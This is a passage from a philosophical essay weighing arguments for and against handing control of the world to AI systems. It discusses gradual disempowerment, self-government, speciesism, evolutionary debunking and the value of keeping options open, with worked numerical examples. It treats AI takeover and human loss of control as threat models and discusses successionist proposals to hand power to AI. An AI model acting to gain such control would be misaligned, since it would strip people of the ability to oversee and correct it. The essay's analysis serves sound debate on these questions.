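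Samuel's more fundamental objection is that value is always value to someone, and that people are valuable to themselves whatever they are worth to the universe. Whether people may favour their own kind for this reason depends partly on what makes control legitimate.

Other critics have tried to explain the movement's appeal. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that successionism relieves the discomfort of people building a technology they think could kill everyone, by letting them see themselves as heroes. That may well explain its popularity in AI companies, though a comforting belief can still be true. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label understates the problem. Torres says many technologists who reject successionism also want the biological species to be replaced, but by enhanced or uploaded versions of themselves.

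### Losing control without deciding to

Faggella and Bentham's Bulldog both imagine that people will choose whether to give up control. Jan Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025 how people could lose it without anyone choosing, a process they call *gradual disempowerment*. Governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. If AI does the work and the fighting, and produces most of the culture, those in charge will have less reason to care what people want.

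People could hand power to AI without meaning to, and without any AI wanting it, because each step could be sensible for whoever takes it. A bank that has a person review every loan will lose business to one that lets AI approve them in seconds. A ministry that relies on AI for its budget gets a better budget, and after some years nobody there can check it. People may still vote and shop, but the important decisions will depend less and less on their votes and purchases.

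If Kulveit and colleagues are right, it is misleading to compare a handoff only with a future in which people stay firmly in charge. Let *H* be the value of lasting human control, *D* the value of this kind of drift and *q* the chance that people who refuse a handoff manage to keep control. A handoff worth *F*, after allowing for its risks, is better than refusing if

F > qH + (1 − q)D.

Suppose *H* is 10, *D* is 1 and *F* is 5. Refusing is worth 9.1 if people have a 90% chance of keeping control, so they should refuse. At a 30% chance it is worth only 3.7, which is less than *F*, so they should hand off. The two choices are worth the same when *q* is about 44%.

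Bentham's Bulldog thinks *q* is low in the long run, because competition will favour whoever relies most on AI. He therefore thinks the real choice is between kinds of handoff, and he is wary of efforts to keep AI out of government. But he supports limits on profit-maximising AI in private companies, where much of the drift might start.

The value of a handoff depends on *q*, though. Humans lose control when companies and governments can't stop racing one another, and the same pressure would lead them to skip his six conditions and hand power to whatever system was ready first. He says that keeping humans in charge permanently would take a very high level of coordination, but his own plan requires worldwide limits on who can build AI and years of testing before anyone relies on it. A world that could do both would have a good chance of keeping humans in control if people wanted that.

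## Reasons for human control that do not depend on human goodness

Even if people are as vengeful and indifferent as their critics think, and somebody has built an AI system with much better values, the case for giving it control still depends on the premise that whoever has the better values should be in charge. The philosopher David Estlund replies to experts who claim power because they know best: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know exactly what her patient should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to control his diet.

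### A right to govern badly

European empires often claimed to rule other peoples for their own good. John Stuart Mill, who spent most of his career at the East India Company, wrote in 1859 that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed to improve them. Few people would defend that view now. The Filipino independence leader Manuel Quezon said he would rather have a government run like hell by Filipinos than one run like heaven by Americans. In 1960 the United Nations General Assembly declared that a lack of political or educational preparation should never be a pretext for delaying independence.

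One explanation of why colonial rule was wrong is that the rulers were not benevolent, as the famines in British India suggest. If that is the whole objection, it doesn't apply to an AI that really is kind. The other explanation is that people have a right to run their own affairs, even if strangers could run them better. Quezon's remark makes sense only on this second view, which implies that a takeover by even the kindest AI would be wrong.

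In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams tests this intuition by imagining visitors from space who are reasonable, extremely benevolent, and much more successful than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they plan to painlessly rid people of their prejudices and some other peculiarities. Williams compares humanity's position to that of a small nation facing assimilation by a larger one. Many people who admire the visitors' record would still want to resist.

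However, people's right to govern themselves does not give them a right to govern animals. Animals, future people and any digital minds that may one day exist have no vote. Williams observes that oppressed human groups come of age when they speak for themselves, but that other animals never will, so people will always act as their trustees. The law can remove a trustee who abuses the position. For example, a court can take a dog away from an owner who starves it, but the owner keeps his vote. By the same reasoning, an AI might deserve authority over slaughterhouses while people kept authority over taxes and marriage. That would be much less than a full handoff, although a trustee for farmed animals would soon want a say in food prices and land use.

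The right to self-government also has limits when the wrongs committed under it are bad enough. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al.) says that free countries let totalitarian ones commit crimes against humanity partly out of respect for national sovereignty, a norm the paper considers usually beneficial. Most people think sovereignty should give way to stop a genocide, and anyone who thinks factory farming is comparably bad could argue that it should give way there too. But stopping an atrocity doesn't give the intervener a right to rule afterwards. For example, Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia ended the Khmer Rouge's mass killings in 1979, but it didn't give Vietnam the right to govern Cambodia forever.

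### Would the public agree?

If people have a right to govern themselves, they can presumably decide to let an AI do some of it. In 2021, researchers at IE University in Spain asked people in 11 countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. In Europe, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain and 75% in China, while 69% of people in the United Kingdom and 60% in the United States were opposed.

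This is more support than one might expect, but the question was about only some of the seats, so human members could still have outvoted the algorithm. Some respondents may simply have liked the idea of fewer politicians. The survey also came out before ChatGPT, when few people had used a system they could imagine in parliament.

Letting an AI govern is also very different from letting it replace humanity. In the comments under *Why I am not a successionist*, an essay by the AI researcher Nina Panickssery, one reader thought most people would very likely oppose replacement in the foreseeable future. Another guessed that people disagree so much about what should come after present-day humans that no outcome would please more than half the population. Neither cited a poll, but the first guess seems safe if replacement means everyone dies, and the second is more plausible for slower changes,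 such as people gradually moving their minds onto computers.

Even majority support might not make a permanent handoff legitimate. Mill thought that a free person could not validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that justified letting him choose. Voters who let an AI govern until the next referendum are delegating power in the ordinary way, but if they also abolish referendums, they make the choice for everyone born afterwards, who had no vote on it.

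### Siding with one's own kind

Panickssery bases her objection to AI successors on preference, not on anyone's rights. She says she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar qualities. She would not agree to have her family killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She accepts that a definition of moral value that required biological humans would be hard to justify, but she thinks this misses the point. She is describing what she wants, and she expects most people to want something similar.

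She doesn't want humanity to stay the same. Very gradual improvement seems acceptable to her if each generation endorses the next and gives birth to it, as happened when apes evolved into people. She contrasts this with a case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. This might be an improvement on a strictly impartial view, but she thinks the chimpanzees would have every reason to object.

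Peter Singer and Matthew Barnett consider this sort of preference speciesist. Barnett suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments and seeing whether they still sound fair. Williams replies that the human case has a different structure. Racists who had to defend themselves rarely treated skin colour as a sufficient reason. They made false, self-serving claims about intelligence or character. But hearing that human beings are in a burning building is alone reason enough to send help. Williams admits that this difference doesn't prove the attitude isn't a prejudice. It does mean that nobody can refute the attitude by exposing a false belief behind it.

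The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that species membership is arbitrary, since it depends on genes or on who can breed with whom. He imagines discovering that half of the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't care much, and he concludes that species doesn't matter. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answers that we would still regard these neighbours as human, because the everyday idea of a human being is older than genetics and has little to do with it. This is a good defence of Williams, but it makes his view less useful for excluding AI systems. If silicon neighbours can count as "one of us", then AI systems that had lived among people for generations might eventually count too.

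One of Panickssery's readers objected that he also has a hardwired urge to defeat and hurt anyone who opposes him, and works hard to suppress it. Another reader thought the comparison misleading, because the urge to hurt opponents interferes with other things people want, while caring about one's own kind usually doesn't. The first replied that for him it does, since he also wants a world with many kinds of happy minds. Both were asking whether a person would keep the preference for their own kind after thinking about it, and the fact that the preference is natural doesn't answer that.

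Partiality also has to be strong to resist large numbers. If a person counts for a thousand times as much as a digital mind, and there are a billion digital minds for each person, the digital minds still outweigh people by

1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000,000 to 1.

Someone who only gives people extra weight would have to accept their replacement if the successors were numerous enough. Panickssery's refusal to accept replacement is more like a parent's refusal to trade a child for any number of happier children.

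At the end of his essay, Williams imagines that the wise and fair-minded alien visitors conclude that human prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until people are gone. Anyone who rejects the human prejudice on principle might have to agree with them, so Williams asks, "Which side are you on?" Singer's answer, which Grau quotes, is that he is on the side that does what is right. Singer considers it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever decide to remove humanity, but says that if one did, people should overcome their tribal instincts and accept the decision. Savulescu allows people to fight back out of self-interest, but Grau points out that this leaves open whether doing so would be morally right.

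Williams also notices that many people distrust group loyalty in the powerful but approve of it, up to a point, in the weak. He doesn't explain why. But if that attitude is sound, a person could reject loyalty to humanity as an excuse for caging chickens and still accept it as a reason to resist being ruled by a superintelligent AI, because people are far more powerful than chickens and would be much weaker than the AI. Williams says that critics of speciesism often have a point about particular ways of treating animals, and Grau finds the moral arguments against factory farming utterly convincing.

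Partiality supports a secure future for people, which may not require control of everything. One of Panickssery's readers suggested a division like Bentham's Bulldog's deal over the solar system, but more generous to humans. Those who want their friends and families to flourish in ordinary human bodies would get the nearest billion light years, and those with more impartial ambitions would get the rest. Another reader objected that the first group would not want to risk everything they care about for someone else's small chance of utopia.

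### Who supplied the standard?

Williams teases atheists who blame religion for much of human misery and expect people to flourish without it. He asks what it says about humanity that humans invented religion, if religion is so terrible. Critics of human values face a related difficulty. They condemn people for ignoring the suffering of hens, but the idea that a hen's suffering matters also came from people. If human moral judgement is as bad as these critics claim, it is unclear why anyone should trust it about hens.

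How serious this difficulty is depends on what morality is. *Moral realists* believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. They can compare ethics to astronomy, in which people build telescopes to study planets they did not invent. People might then judge well enough to detect some of their own moral mistakes, and an AI might find moral truths that people have missed.

*Anti-realists* deny that there are moral facts of this kind. Some of them, called *constructivists*, think moral truths are whatever a suitable process of reflection would produce from the attitudes people already have. Constructivists can still condemn factory farming, since a person may fail by standards she accepts or would accept after thinking harder. But they would have no reason to call an AI's conclusions better than human ones if the AI started from quite different attitudes. For them, the strongest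 case for handing control to AI is that it would act on people's own values more faithfully than people do.

Bernard Williams calls it an illusion to think that anything outside human life could license some human concerns and condemn others. He says that people can favour humanity without taking up the point of view of the universe. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of university class notes, objects that if so, critics of this favouritism don't need that point of view either, since people who side with animals are human too and can argue from human sympathy. This seems right, and it means that the human origin of moral standards doesn't protect people from criticism. It may, however, affect who is entitled to act on the criticism.

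Williams also worries about trying to be perfectly impartial. Many utilitarians judge actions by imagining an ideal observer who knows about all suffering and cares about all of it equally. Williams thinks that taking in every creature's pain at once, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would destroy the planet if they could. Singer and Savulescu reply that their observer would also take in all the happiness. Grau doubts that this would console any sane, decent person who felt that much pain.

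Grau's defence works for an observer with human feelings, but an AI might weigh pain and pleasure without being overwhelmed by either. It would then have to decide whether pleasure outweighs pain overall, and nobody knows whether it does for wild animals. The argument is therefore a better reason to withhold power from an AI that cares only about reducing suffering than to reject impartiality in general.

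### The baobab pill

A realist who hopes that people can detect their own mistakes has to consider where people's moral beliefs came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe this. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

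A *debunking argument* treats evolution as the pill. Natural selection favoured beliefs that helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, whether or not the beliefs were true. Suppose you start out thinking that there is an even chance that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. If evolution would have given people that belief with a probability of 90% when it is true and 90% when it is false, then finding that you have the belief leaves the probability at

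(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 50%.

The strong feeling that they deserve it adds no evidence. If the chance of holding the belief when it is false were somewhat lower, say 60%, the answer would rise to 60%. So the argument is only as strong as the claim that moral truth had no influence on how evolution shaped our beliefs.

Philosophers have challenged several attitudes in this debate, including retribution, egoism and speciesism, by questioning how people came to hold them. If people learned to look down on digital minds because their ancestors had no opportunity to cooperate with any, that bias might be poorly founded. Dale and Saad conclude that it is far from obvious that developers should align powerful AI with human preferences. They mention sociopaths and sadists, and say that humanity's moral record suggests that doing so could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

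This apparent argument for letting AI overrule people is hard to limit to their bad values, because evolution also gave them sympathy, parental love and a dislike of pain. The most ambitious debunkers conclude that all moral beliefs are equally unjustified, in which case nobody could choose good values for an AI or condemn people's bad ones. Dale and Saad consider the broadest versions the least plausible, and describe debunking arguments in general as extremely controversial.

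If natural selection gives us reason to doubt human moral beliefs because it shaped them without regard to their truth, training gives us the same reason to doubt an AI's. A model learns the answers that people approve of, whether or not they are morally true. An AI could escape this problem only by reasoning its way to better values, and it would have to start from beliefs that came from people or from training.

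Constructivism offers partial protection, because it holds that there is no independent moral truth that evolution could have led us to miss. But a constructivist who learned that her contempt for strangers was left over from ancient tribal conflict might decide to give it up. The fact about evolution would then have changed what was right by her own theory.

### Keeping the option open

People who aren't sure which values are right have a reason to keep control for now, since handing it to AI systems later would be easier than taking it back.

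Some invented numbers show what this option could be worth. Suppose that an AI has a 70% chance of having good values, in which case its rule would be worth 100, and a 30% chance of having bad ones, in which case it would be worth −100. Permanent human control is worth 10. Handing over immediately is then worth

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40.

If people wait until they know what the AI is like, and hand over only if its values are good, they can expect

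0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73.

The second figure assumes that people will choose well once they know. Barnett doubts that they would, since he expects them to spend the benefits of AI mostly on themselves. Let *u* be the chance that people act on what they learn, and suppose that otherwise they selfishly keep control forever. Waiting is then worth

73u + 10(1 − u) = 10 + 63u,

which is more than 40 only if *u* is above about 48%. Barnett's reply is therefore a serious one. But the people who would have to make a good choice later are much like the people who would have to choose the right AI today, and they would know more. Anyone who thinks they would misuse the option should also worry that they would botch the handoff.

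Human control is not perfectly reversible either. Some philosophers have proposed a *long reflection*, in which humanity would make itself safe and then spend a very long time deciding what to do with the universe. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes Hanson's objection that many small local choices can add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war. A government powerful enough to keep every option open might be hard to remove.

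This reduces the advantage of waiting but doesn't remove it. When a culture drifts in a bad direction, some of its members usually notice and can try to change it. After a handoff, they might notice and be unable to do anything.

The AI's values could also change after the handoff. Dale and Saad point out that an AI capable of following debunking arguments may meet new ones after training. An AI taught to give up speciesism because that attitude grew out of tribal instincts might overgeneralize and give up its concern for friends and family as well. Hiding such arguments from a capable AI probably wouldn't work, because it could find them by itself or guess that someone had hidden them for a reason. The risk is especially high under Bentham's Bulldog's proposal, which calls for an AI that keeps revising its values.

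### What people would want if they thought longer

Waiting is worth more if people's values would improve in the meantime. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, proposed that a powerful AI should follow humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together. The AI would act where these wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. People would supply the values, but a vengeful wish would count only if they would still have it under those conditions.

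It is hard to say whether it would. Britain hanged people in front of large crowds until 1868, and hardly anyone there would now take their children to watch. But attitudes to punishment don't move in only one direction. According to Gallup, American support for the death penalty rose from 42% in 1966 to 80% in 1994, then fell to just over half. Supporting execution is also different from wanting the offender to suffer, so one may decline while much of the other remains.

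Broader moral change is more encouraging. Althaus and co-authors note that in 250 years classical liberalism spread from a handful of philosophers to become an ideal that most governments at least claim to share. But reflection was only one cause, because liberal countries also became rich, which attracted people who had never read the philosophers. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* examines why ideologies spread regardless of whether they are true, and the same question applies to ideologies one likes. Many countries have also become less democratic over the past two decades.

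The love of wilderness has changed more than the wish for revenge. Many early European settlers in America saw wild land as desolate and threatening, and admiration for it became common only after it had become scarcer and safer. An attitude this recent could disappear again. But some people who have thought about it far longer than most still hold it. Williams found the idea of policing nature to stop animals from harming each other "altogether crazy", though Jeff McMahan, who has also thought about the question at length, thinks there is a moral reason to reduce predation.

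If extrapolated people still disagreed about this, no amount of wealth would settle it. One of Panickssery's readers imagines Bob, who would accept nothing in exchange for the destruction of Earth's ecosystems, and Bill, who would accept nothing in exchange for endless animal suffering inside them. Giving each his own galaxy wouldn't help, because each cares about what happens in the other's. An AI that held back whenever people disagreed would let predators keep hunting, so Bob would get his way without persuading anyone.

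Reflection might also lead people to conclusions that many of them would hate. Another reader thought it plausible that most people, after reflection, would regard having a child without genetic or other enhancements as child abuse. Other humans would then outvote Panickssery, who wants humanity to continue through its own descendants. The result could also depend on people's attitudes when the process began, which would give propagandists a reason to influence those attitudes beforehand.

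### Fanatics who think it over

Althaus and co-authors warn that fanatics may endorse their values even after this kind of idealisation. A fanatic believes he has found an authority that cannot be wrong. The Khmer Rouge, for example, had a slogan that their organisation could not make mistakes. More information may not help a fanatic if he uses the authority to decide what counts as information. He also regards doubt as wicked, so becoming more like the person he wishes he were might make him more certain.

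Learning the facts would still remove some fanatical beliefs. Nazi racial theory, for example, made claims about biology that a better-informed person would know are false. Althaus and co-authors add that many fanatics can reform, and that a "Bayesian Nazi", who updated his beliefs on the evidence, would lack the absolute certainty that defines a fanatic. But the hatred might survive and find a new justification, and a believer in eternal punishment may have made no factual mistake that anyone could correct.

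Yudkowsky's proposal limits the damage by including everyone. At least hundreds of millions of people hold fanatical views, according to Althaus and co-authors, but they hate different enemies, so their wishes would rarely agree with each other's or with anyone else's. A single ruler with an obedient AI would not be checked by other people's wishes. Even if he asked the AI what he would want after a thousand years of thought, the answer would start from his values alone, and he could ignore it if he didn't like it.
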